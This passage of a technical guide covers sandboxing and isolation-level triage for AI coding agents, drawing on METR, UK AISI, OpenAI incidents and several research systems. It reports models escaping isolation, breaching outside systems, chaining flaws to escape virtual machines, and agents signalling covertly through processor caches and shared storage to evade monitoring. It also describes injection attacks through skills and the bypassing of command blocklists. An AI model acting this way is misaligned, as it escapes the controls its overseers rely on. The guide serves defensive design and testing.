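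For high-risk work, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an expert approve the plan before anything runs. That seems a good time to check the roles too, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. The role scheme was a suggestion for future systems. In 2025, CrewAI, one of the agent frameworks in the guide, could limit the tools for each task but had no such roles.

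### Levels for testing AI models

Organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities run model-written code all the time, and some of their tests ask the model to break out of its sandbox. In August 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, released a set of tools for confining agents during tests, along with a protocol for choosing between them. As UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, the protocol classifies isolation on three separate scales:

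- Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code.
- Host covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it.
- Network covers which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

Separate scales for host and network isolation prevent the common mistake of treating a virtual machine as strong isolation whatever its network connection. Claude Cowork leaked files from inside an intact virtual machine because the route out was open. It would have rated high for host isolation and much lower for network isolation. In the npm example, the agent has to run code and download packages, so the developer could set host isolation high and limit network access to the package registry.

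Senior responsible owners and technical leads still choose the settings case by case, using the protocol's standard questions. This is reasonable for a planned evaluation, but a developer who opens several unfamiliar projects a week can't hold a meeting about each one.

The evaluation group METR has a scheme closer to a fixed rule. Its *Isolation Levels* describes the two levels in Hawk, METR's system for running tests. At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container and each test sets its own network access. At the strict level, programs can't gain privileges they didn't start with, and a hardened runtime such as gVisor or a microVM normally separates them from the shared kernel. They can contact only the addresses that the person launching the tests has allowed.

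| Who | What they decide in Hawk |
| :- | :- |
| The operator, who runs the installation | The default level and which hardened runtimes are available |
| The user who launches a batch of tests | The level for the batch, even below the operator's default, and the addresses that strict tests may contact |
| The same user, for one test in the batch | A higher level than the rest of the batch, but not a lower one |
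| The author of a test | Its network access, but only at the standard level |

At the strict level, Hawk rejects a test whose files request network access when the user has allowed none. It also rejects tests that set their own DNS server, tests that add new cases while running, and tests taken by a person, who would have no way to log in. Most of these rejections happen before any test in the batch has run, and the error names the setting. Hawk never disables a strict control without telling the user just to get a test running, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

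Coding harnesses could usefully copy the rule in the last row of the table, which stops a test's author from loosening the test's confinement at the strict level. A repository's author shouldn't be able to loosen the repository's confinement either. Hawk also keeps the login for the model outside the sandbox, in a program METR calls the trusted process. The agent's commands run outside that process.

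One line in the settings can give a strict test access to the whole internet, so the level is a poor guide to the risk of data theft unless one also knows which addresses the test can reach. Some model providers run web searches on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply, and METR advises treating such a tool as network access. None of the hardened runtimes supports graphics processors, so a user can make an exception for a test that needs one, but that part of the test then shares the machine's kernel. METR suggests making up for this with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval or a dedicated machine.

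### Taking frontier training offline

In 2026, OpenAI moved from judging its training jobs one by one to a single rule for its most advanced models. In July, one of its agents had escaped isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was reviewing each job before letting it resume. Some jobs stayed paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments.

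*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that on September 20 an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the DNS configuration and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days. On October 23, it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which announced offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models inside the company. The rule doesn't cover models released to customers.

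IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) lists OpenAI's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In other words, nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model will behave, whether a monitor will notice if it doesn't, or whether outside systems would withstand it. If those judgements are unreliable, sorting training jobs into safe and unsafe ones would be too, which is a good argument for treating them all alike.

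A blanket rule also makes violations easier to recognize. If no job may reach the internet, any connection is a breach, and nobody has to work out whether it served a permitted purpose. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes safeguards OpenAI published on November 18. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

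The rule has a drawback, because models need practice at finding information and using websites. 程 reports that OpenAI built a substitute from a large stock of indexed and cached web pages, which models can search and browse offline. On a much smaller scale, a company could do something similar for its coding agents by keeping an internal copy of the packages it uses. The agents could then install packages without an open connection, and developers would have less reason to ask for an exception.

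However, choosing a level doesn't guarantee that the isolation works. The September model got out through a configuration error, which a stricter label on the job wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI therefore had its strongest models attack the new environment. The models combined several flaws to escape a virtual machine and run code on the host computer. Agents in separate tasks also found a way to signal to each other. One changed the state of the processor's cache, and the other measured how quickly it could read data. After OpenAI began monitoring that channel, the agents turned to shared storage.

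### What administrators can fix for everyone

Companies can also set rules for their developers. Yan mentions that Claude Code supports centrally managed policies, and an organization can require the VS Code sandbox. The effect on isolation depends on whether such a policy sets a default or a minimum level.

Hawk has both a default and a minimum. An operator can make strict the default for everyone, but a user can return a batch to standard with one line. The batch's level is then the minimum for every test in it, though a single test can be set higher. A default is enough for people who have never thought about isolation, and in Prasakis's survey that was the most common reason for not using it. A default does little to stop a developer who finds the sandbox annoying and knows which setting turns it off.

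A minimum isolation level also has to hold throughout the session. An administrator who requires Claude Code's sandbox needs to prevent commands from running without it when it can't start, and to turn off reruns outside it.

Even a complete policy only covers the harness that applies it. A developer can copy the failed command into an ordinary terminal or install a different agent. Rules about the machine are harder to avoid, because if production keys are never on developers' laptops, no choice of harness or permission mode can expose them there.

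Administrators know the company's systems but not the individual task. They can write a rule for strangers' code, but they can't tell that today's repository came from a recruiter. They could instead base the rule on something a program can check, such as whether the repository is on the company's own server. This will misclassify some projects, and malware like Shai-Hulud can infect internal repositories too, so the company's own code still needs some isolation, though less than strangers' code.

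### When users write the rules

Yan's study of people without a software background also tested whether they protect themselves better by making rules in advance. One group of 34 participants decided on all 18 actions of the simulated day. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight of the actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for the participant to decide.

The remaining 35 participants first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

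| | Decided on every action | Model handled some actions | Wrote rules first |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. It also did worse than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

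The rules failed mainly because 114 of the 140 said "ask", which returned most of the overreaching actions to the participants as prompts.

| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Blocked | Ran |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. The "allow" and "never" rules together stopped 31 of 46 overreaching actions, or about two thirds, while people answering prompts under an "ask" rule stopped one third. People who choose "never" may be more cautious, so forcing everyone to decide in advance might not work as well.

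Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want in several example cases, but they didn't always stick to those views. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they themselves had said should never happen. Every action involving private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all of that overreach without blocking anything the task needed. Only ten of the 35 chose that rule, though they had no way of knowing what the agent would do. For other kinds of action, participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions the task needed.

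Yan's design can't show why the rule-writers approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while the group that decided on everything approved only 40%. Part of the reason may be that some of the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so never saw a prompt, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the rule-writers also blocked less in total. Perhaps a prompt looks safer to someone who has already written a rule. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, in the original random sample.

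Administrators might not repeat these mistakes. The participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, had nothing at stake, and could write only four very broad rules. An administrator can write a rule for a particular database or address, check a draft against records of what agents have done, and correct it later.

Yan's participants kept the decision for themselves when they chose "ask", but an administrator who chooses it leaves the decision to developers, who approve nearly every permission prompt. The administrator therefore has more reason to settle the matter in advance, although colleagues' complaints about blocked work will be a reason not to. The experiment also concerned permission for actions rather than isolation levels. An isolation level does settle the matter in advance, since a script can't read keys that aren't in its container and no permission prompt is needed.

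Rules about kinds of action need something to sort actions into those kinds, and Yan also tested a model for this. It read the names and descriptions of 120 tools and labelled what each could do. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading. When Yan simulated "never" rules using these labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Of ten tools chosen for being difficult, five got different action labels on a second run. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The planner that assigns roles in plan-then-execute has a similar weakness, because a model still decides when a fixed rule applies.

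### Missing features in current systems

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals, looking for systems that make users' own permission rules practical. They found three recurring aims: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code or the user instead of a model. Every proposal addressed at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three. The aims conflict to some extent. For example, rules in plain language are easy to write but have to be interpreted before they can be enforced.

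Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026 were generally better at this, with some odd gaps. Claude Cowork had no way to withdraw access to a folder, and an old session kept its access when a user reopened it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings at all. It opened Gmail without approval, although ChatGPT needed approval to do so in an ordinary chat. The companies may have changed these products since the tests.

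The review covers permissions for actions, not how well any product sets isolation levels. But an isolation rule needs the same features, especially a way to withdraw access when a project changes. Enforcement is the easier part for isolation, since the operating system or virtual machine does it without relying on a model.

### The cost of a poor fit

A rule that treats everyone alike will be wrong for some people. Michael and Roesner give the example of an agent that may send passport details only to recognized airlines. This rule is too strict for a customer of a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. When a rule sets isolation levels, a poor fit either adds overhead for protection that a task doesn't need or leaves a dangerous task without enough protection.

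The earlier break-even figures show how much this matters. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a year. In 100 of them, the agent runs a stranger's code, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 per task. In the other 9,900, the chance is 1 in 10,000 per task. Isolation costs 15 dollars per task and avoids a loss of 45,000 dollars if there is an attack.

| Rule | Cost of isolation | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
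| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Isolate every task | $150,000 | $89,550 | −$60,450 |
| Isolate strangers' code only | $1,500 | $45,000 | $43,500 |
| The same, but 20 of the 100 go unrecognized | $1,200 | $36,000 | $34,800 |
| Isolate every task, at $1 each | $10,000 | $89,550 | $79,550 |

A rule that sorts tasks is well worth having when isolation is expensive, even if it misses one in five projects from strangers. If isolation is cheap, though, isolating every task is better than even perfect sorting. A $1 sandbox may protect less than a $15 container, but in this example it is still the better choice if it avoids at least $27,000 in losses per attack. Making isolation cheaper could therefore help more than refining the task classes.

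These figures assume that people follow the rule. Many developers already start sessions in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and a rule that breaks their tools gives them another reason to work around it. A stranger's project with unusual requirements is more likely than a familiar one to fail inside a container, so developers may drop the isolation on the tasks that need it most.

Hawk deals with this by offering official exceptions. A user who needs a graphics processor or access to a particular website writes that into the batch's settings and keeps the other strict controls. This leaves a record for the administrator, which a developer who switches the sandbox off in frustration does not. A company that saw the same exception repeatedly would know where its rule fits badly.

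However, the narrow exception has to be at least as convenient as the broad one, and in Hawk it sometimes isn't. If a user names a website, strict tests can reach only that exact name, on the two standard web ports. If the user types an asterisk instead, the tests can reach every address on every port. Someone whose test needs a database on an unusual port will be tempted to type the asterisk.

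## Combining the checks into one procedure and testing it

Even with a fixed rule, someone must decide which class a new task belongs to. In several proposals from 2025 and 2026, software classifies the task, either before it starts or while it runs. Most of these proposals set how closely a model reviews the agent or which actions the agent may take, and only a few can choose a sandbox. The same methods could also set isolation levels.

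### Letting software choose

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe AgentRunner, which handles jobs such as schedules and training programmes for chain businesses. It gives each task a risk score:

$$R = 0.35\,o + 0.25\,n + 0.25\,x + 0.15\,h$$

Here $o$ is the severity of the operation, from 0 for reading to 1 for the most serious changes, and $n$ is the number of records affected, scaled from 0 to 1. $x$ is 1 if the task crosses between brands or locations and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is the share of similar tasks that failed in the last 30 days. Tasks that only read, stay within one brand and location, and score at most 0.25 get the Light tier, where no second model reviews the plan. The Standard tier adds that review, and the Full tier also adds a check of the result and a way to repair failures.

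A batch update ($o = 0.7$) to a moderate number of records ($n = 0.5$) across two brands, with a 10% failure rate, scores 0.635. Pan and Hou set the threshold for Full isolation at 0.6, so they intend such a task to run in Full. But their printed rule puts every task that writes data in Standard, whatever its score. About 15% of tasks ran in Full, so the working system presumably follows a different rule. In a real policy, this kind of mistake would weaken the checks on the riskiest tasks, and a reader could easily miss it.

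The tier rises during the task if, for example, the agent in a Light task picks a tool that writes. The agent can't lower it, but an administrator can, and so can the coordinating model once it has resolved the reason for the rise.

On 537 real tasks, AgentRunner succeeded 88.9% of the time at 4.1 cents a task, compared with 85.2% at 9.8 cents when every task ran in the Full tier. High-risk operations went unreviewed at about the same rate in both set-ups (0.5% and 0.6%). The tier first assigned was wrong for about 3.4% of tasks. The Light tier had the highest rate of unreviewed high-risk operations, 1.2%, so the mistakes were concentrated among tasks scored as low-risk. AgentRunner can correct many of these mistakes because it detects when a task starts to write. But a malicious test script would already have run by then, and none of the four inputs covers who wrote the code.

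A single score also doesn't show what to do about the risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk statistically, makes the related criticism that AgentRunner doesn't split risk into parts that someone could diagnose and regulate separately. The parts matter for isolation because a stranger's code calls for a different restriction than a production key on the machine.

Other proposals rate the agent instead of the task. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent from 0 to 3 on each of twelve criteria, such as how independently it plans and how much it remembers between sessions. The average determines how closely the system monitors the agent. Suspicious behaviour triggers one of four responses: closer monitoring, a stop on new plans, the loss of some tools, or a move to an isolated environment where tools return realistic but harmless answers. In 1,033 synthetic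 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. The blocking rate is the relevant figure for theft, because detection doesn't recover a stolen key. Language models generated the scenarios and judged the results, and supply-chain compromise was out of scope.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also sorts whole agents into tiers, using twelve dimensions that include memory and the scope of the agent's decisions. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit that runs agents in "execution rings" with resource limits. The agent's trust score determines its ring, and an agent that scores at least 900 out of 1,000 gets full access to the system. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning it. This is again judgement by reputation, here the agent's own, so an agent with months of good behaviour could open a recruiter's coding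 test with the least isolation.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to choosing an isolation level. Before each action, it checks whether the user's task authorizes the action, which file or message prompted it, and what it would probably do. AIRGuard can then allow the action, record it, ask the user, inspect it, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. It doesn't allow an unauthorized action just because the estimated risk is low.

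On 91 attacks delivered through skills and helper files, AIRGuard cut the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 88% to 84%. On a second benchmark, the share completed with Claude Haiku 4.5 fell much further, from 94% to 76%. In 11 of the 17 attacks that still succeeded against two OpenAI models, AIRGuard hadn't classified the decisive action as dangerous. It blocked one attack by stopping the agent when it tried to go from reading files to running a bundled test program. That wouldn't help much with `npm test`, because the developer has asked the agent to run the tests.

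*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar design that creates a new list of permitted operations for each tool call. The list depends on the agent's identity, where its inputs came from and whether untrusted material has reached its memory. This is the right kind of evidence for handling a stranger's repository, but the design depends on accurate labels, and a package from a hijacked account would be labeled as trusted.

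*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) varies the approval step according to the code's risk but keeps the isolation the same. A program scores the code an agent has written, blocks the riskiest, sends other high-risk code to a person for approval, and uses a container to run any code that passes. The container adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds on a cold start. The score can't cover every risk, since a short script may do little except start a program from an unknown source, but even low-scoring code runs in the container.

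### Four steps, in order

The procedure below combines parts of these systems with the evidence on developers, agents and reviewers. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

1. Before any program opens the project, a rule gives unknown code a minimum isolation level.
2. Inside that environment, fixed checks run. They may raise the level or stop the task.
3. A model reads the request, the project and the results of the checks. It may raise the level but not lower it.
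4. A named person may lower the level and must record the reason.

Code counts as unknown if it comes from outside the company or has changed since somebody last accepted it. A sensible minimum for unknown code is a disposable container or virtual machine that holds no personal credentials and can contact only a package registry. The harness starts inside that environment. Familiar code runs in the ordinary sandbox.

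### The minimum level

The minimum comes first because it is the only step that works when nobody notices anything wrong. It also covers the moment when a harness opens a folder, which the later checks can't, and it applies to people who have never thought about isolation.

Whoever sets up the procedure should put its controls where the agent can't change them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from incidents at AI companies, recommends enforcing network limits outside the machines the agent controls and treating package mirrors as security boundaries. It also recommends using decoy credentials wherever a task doesn't need real ones, since a stolen decoy grants no access and can trigger an alert when someone tries to use it.

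The main objection to a minimum isolation level is the inconvenience to developers. Most unknown projects are harmless, some won't build in a container, and a developer who has to wait may open the project in an ordinary terminal instead. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's system for training agents, which supports several kinds of sandbox because no single kind suits every task. For instance, it uses full virtual machines for tasks that need a particular operating system. A company would also need more than one kind of sandbox, or its minimum would block some legitimate work.

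The delay in starting a sandbox is easier to fix. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on a system that manages containers across many machines. Each session gets a fresh sandbox from a pool kept ready. *Sandlock* (2026) is designed to start a lighter sandbox in under 10 milliseconds and to let the program outside it adjust its rules while the code runs. This lighter sandbox would suit familiar code, but it is a weaker choice for a stranger's project because it still shares the machine's kernel.

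When a task needs the network, its minimum isolation level has to allow some network access. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) places running tests and installing temporary dependencies in an isolated middle tier, and network access in a top tier that needs a person's approval. Under that scheme, an internal copy of the packages would avoid an approval at every installation.

### Checks and a model that can only raise the level

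The fixed checks look for changed files, settings that start programs, credentials in the environment, and packages with a suspicious name, source or version. They take little compute, and hostile text can't manipulate them. They also leave less for the model to review. In *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules handle actions first and pass what they can't settle to a model, so the volume of model reviews is only 13.8% of the volume the rules handle. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex, this arrangement cut the success rate of attacks hidden in skills from 39.6% to 2.6% and left the agent's task success rate almost unchanged.

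Fixed checks are easy to evade once an attacker knows them. Rashidi describes a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Passing the checks shows only that the project avoided the mistakes they cover, so it should never lower the level.

The model can look for what the rules miss, such as a build script that reads credentials for no obvious reason. It can raise the isolation level but not lower it, because the project it reads may contain text written to deceive it. If the model is deceived, the minimum level still applies. If it could lower the level, the same text could let the attacker's code run outside the container. The recruiter's test was too risky to run without isolation even after an accurate reviewer reported no problems.

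The objection to this procedure is that levels only ever go up, so mistakes accumulate. About 3% of the tasks in AgentRunner's Standard tier were simple queries that had been moved up by mistake, often because they mentioned several brands. Those tasks took a median of 4.2 seconds longer. Moving a half-finished coding task to a virtual machine could take many minutes, which is a good reason to run the model before the work starts.

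*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tests a more flexible design. A guard reviews each action, and a container without network access runs it. When the guard approves a web request that the container would block, a program outside the container makes the request. This allows legitimate traffic that a strict container would block, but one mistaken approval opens a way out of the container, so the design is better suited to familiar code.

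The model may add little once unknown code is already in a virtual machine without credentials, though it can still close the network after installation or stop the task. It is probably most useful for familiar code, where the starting isolation level is low and an infected package can arrive in an ordinary update.

### A named person who can lower it

Some tasks will need more access than the minimum allows, and a person may know why that is reasonable. For example, the repository may belong to a new supplier whose engineers the company has met, or a test may need a graphics processor. The record of each exception should give the exact version of the code, the restriction lifted, the reason, the name of the person who approved it and an end date. Naming the approver gives that person a clear reason to refuse, which a developer with a deadline doesn't have.

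The decision should cover access and origin, because people are poor at judging whether code is safe. Somebody can check a reason like "the tests need a graphics processor", but not one like "the code looks fine". The person should also lift one restriction at a time. If the recruiter's test has to download a file from another website, the company can allow that address without putting any credentials in the virtual machine.

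The named person may approve everything, as developers do with permission prompts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives credit for human approval only if the log contains evidence that the approvals are substantive. A setting that requires approval isn't enough. Safeguards can also be easily weakened. In AgentRunner, trusted users can release a blocked operation with one click, and the system turns a block into a warning when the reviewing model's confidence is low.

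Requests must also be rare enough for the approver to read. If the approver receives 50 a day, the minimum is poorly suited to the work, and changing it would help more than adding a second approver. A developer working alone makes and approves their own requests. Writing down a reason still makes them pause, but nobody else checks it.

### What each arrangement costs over 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are malicious. Each malicious task costs the company $50,000, or $5,000 if isolated. Isolation costs $15 a task. Without isolation, the expected loss is 10 × $50,000 = $500,000. Isolating everything costs $150,000, and the ten attacks still cost $50,000, for a total of $200,000.

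The company could also isolate only the tasks that a judge flags. If the judge catches a share $r$ of the malicious tasks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the total cost in dollars is

$$15\,(10r + 9{,}990f) + 10\,[5{,}000r + 50{,}000(1 - r)]$$

The total cost has two parts, isolation and attacks. A model that catches 89% of malicious tasks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones flags 8.9 malicious tasks and 499.5 harmless ones on average. Isolating these 508.4 tasks at $15 each costs $7,626. The 8.9 attacks it catches cost $44,500, and the 1.1 it misses cost $55,000. A developer who catches 13.6% of malicious tasks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones isolates only 301 tasks but misses 8.64 attacks, which cost $432,000.

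The last row of the table adds a minimum isolation level to the model. It assumes that 1,000 of the tasks involve unknown code and include 8 of the 10 attacks. The company isolates all of these and leaves the other 9,000 tasks to the model.

| Arrangement | Tasks isolated | Cost of isolation | Cost of attacks | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| No isolation | 0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer decides | 301 | $4,516 | $438,800 | $443,316 |
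| Isolate everything | 10,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Model decides | 508 | $7,626 | $99,500 | $107,126 |
| Minimum for unknown code, model for the rest | 1,452 | $21,775 | $59,900 | $81,675 |

Both catch rates in this comparison come from Anthropic's experiment on approving single commands, and nobody knows whether they hold for judging whole tasks. The false-alarm rates, losses and costs are illustrative. The totals also leave out the price of running the model and the time people spend on requests.

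The ranking depends heavily on the cost of isolation and the model's catch rate. Isolating everything beats the model alone if isolation costs less than about $5.20 a task, or if the catch rate is below about 68%. A catch rate that low is quite plausible, because a reviewer can easily miss harm hidden in a project's own tools. At a catch rate of 40%, the model alone would cost about $328,000, compared with about $126,000 for the model with a minimum level, so the minimum makes the company much less dependent on the catch rate, which it doesn't know.

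At the original catch rate, adding the minimum saves money if unknown code accounts for at least 3 of the 10 attacks. But isolating every task is the cheapest arrangement in the table if isolation costs less than about $1.16 a task and protects just as well.

Raising the catch rate by one percentage point is worth about $4,500, and raising the false alarm rate by one point costs about $1,500. So the model should flag more readily as long as the catch rate rises at least one point for every three points of false alarms.

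Even then, only about nine of the 508 tasks the model flags are malicious, or 1.75%. A person who cancelled every flag would be right 98% of the time, but the company would lose roughly $500,000 again. The fourth step therefore requires a reason that someone can check, and a long run of harmless flags doesn't show that the model is useless.

### Testing with planted cases

Real attacks are too rare to show how well a triage works, so the company has to create its own test attacks. One test case might be a small repository whose test script tries to read a decoy key and send it to an address the company controls. Each test case should be paired with a harmless version that has the same request and the same visible commands. Other pairs could cover a misspelled package, a Git setting that starts a program, and a file that changes after somebody has accepted the project.

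Liu and colleagues describe useful rules for building such cases. Each case runs in an environment that records unsafe actions but blocks their outside effects. The request has to sound natural, and the agent must be able to finish the task safely, so that a safe result doesn't simply mean the task failed. People then check the final cases. The planted harm must cause no real damage even if every safeguard fails, because in some tests they all will.

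Someone other than the person who wrote the rules should write the test cases. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the papers he surveyed assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Testing AgentRunner's printed rule on a risky batch update would have exposed its mistake. Rashidi also finds that studies almost never compare isolation designs with access-control designs on the same benchmark. A company can at least run the same cases twice, once with its triage and once with every task in a sandbox.

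The test should report catch and false-alarm rates separately. Overall accuracy is useless here because a triage that never isolated anything would classify about 99.9% of the 10,000 tasks above correctly. The test also needs enough planted cases, since a triage that catches 30 out of 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. In the recruiter's test, a reviewer would have to miss fewer than about 3.3% of attacks to replace isolation, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 90 cases without a miss.

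Testers should record what happened rather than rely on the label in a log. In the system from *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a refusal labelled "sandbox" may not mean that the sandbox denied access while the program ran. It is safer to check whether the script read the decoy file and whether anything arrived at the test address.

The same cases should appear both early and late in long sessions. Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands less often after 50 prompts, and a model may lose an earlier restriction when the harness condenses the conversation. Jing and colleagues conclude that many systems look safer in one-shot tests than in realistic sessions. Assigning the early and late positions at random prevents the harder cases from ending up in one group. The test should be repeated whenever the model or harness changes, since either change can alter the result.

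A company can test the human step by planting requests to lower the isolation level, in addition to planting malicious projects. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when. Some requests should have a good reason and others a poor one, or one that doesn't match the access requested. If the named person grants both kinds equally often, the approval step isn't separating justified requests from unjustified ones.

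### Signs that the triage is failing

These patterns in the tests and logs deserve attention:

- A planted script reads a decoy key or reaches the test address at a level that should have prevented it.
- The harness can't start the sandbox and carries on without it.
- The named person grants nearly every request, or grants them within seconds.
- Many requests give the same reason, which suggests that the minimum doesn't fit a common kind of work.
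- Lowered levels have no end date, or still apply after the code has changed.
- The model raises the level for almost every project, or for almost none.
- The catch rate falls late in sessions or after an update.
- Fewer unknown projects pass through the procedure although developers download as many as before.

The last sign is the easiest to miss, because a developer who opens a project in an ordinary terminal leaves no entry in the triage log. Comparing that log with the company's download records would reveal some of these cases. If a planted attack gets through, the company should raise the minimum isolation level for that kind of project until it fixes the check that failed.
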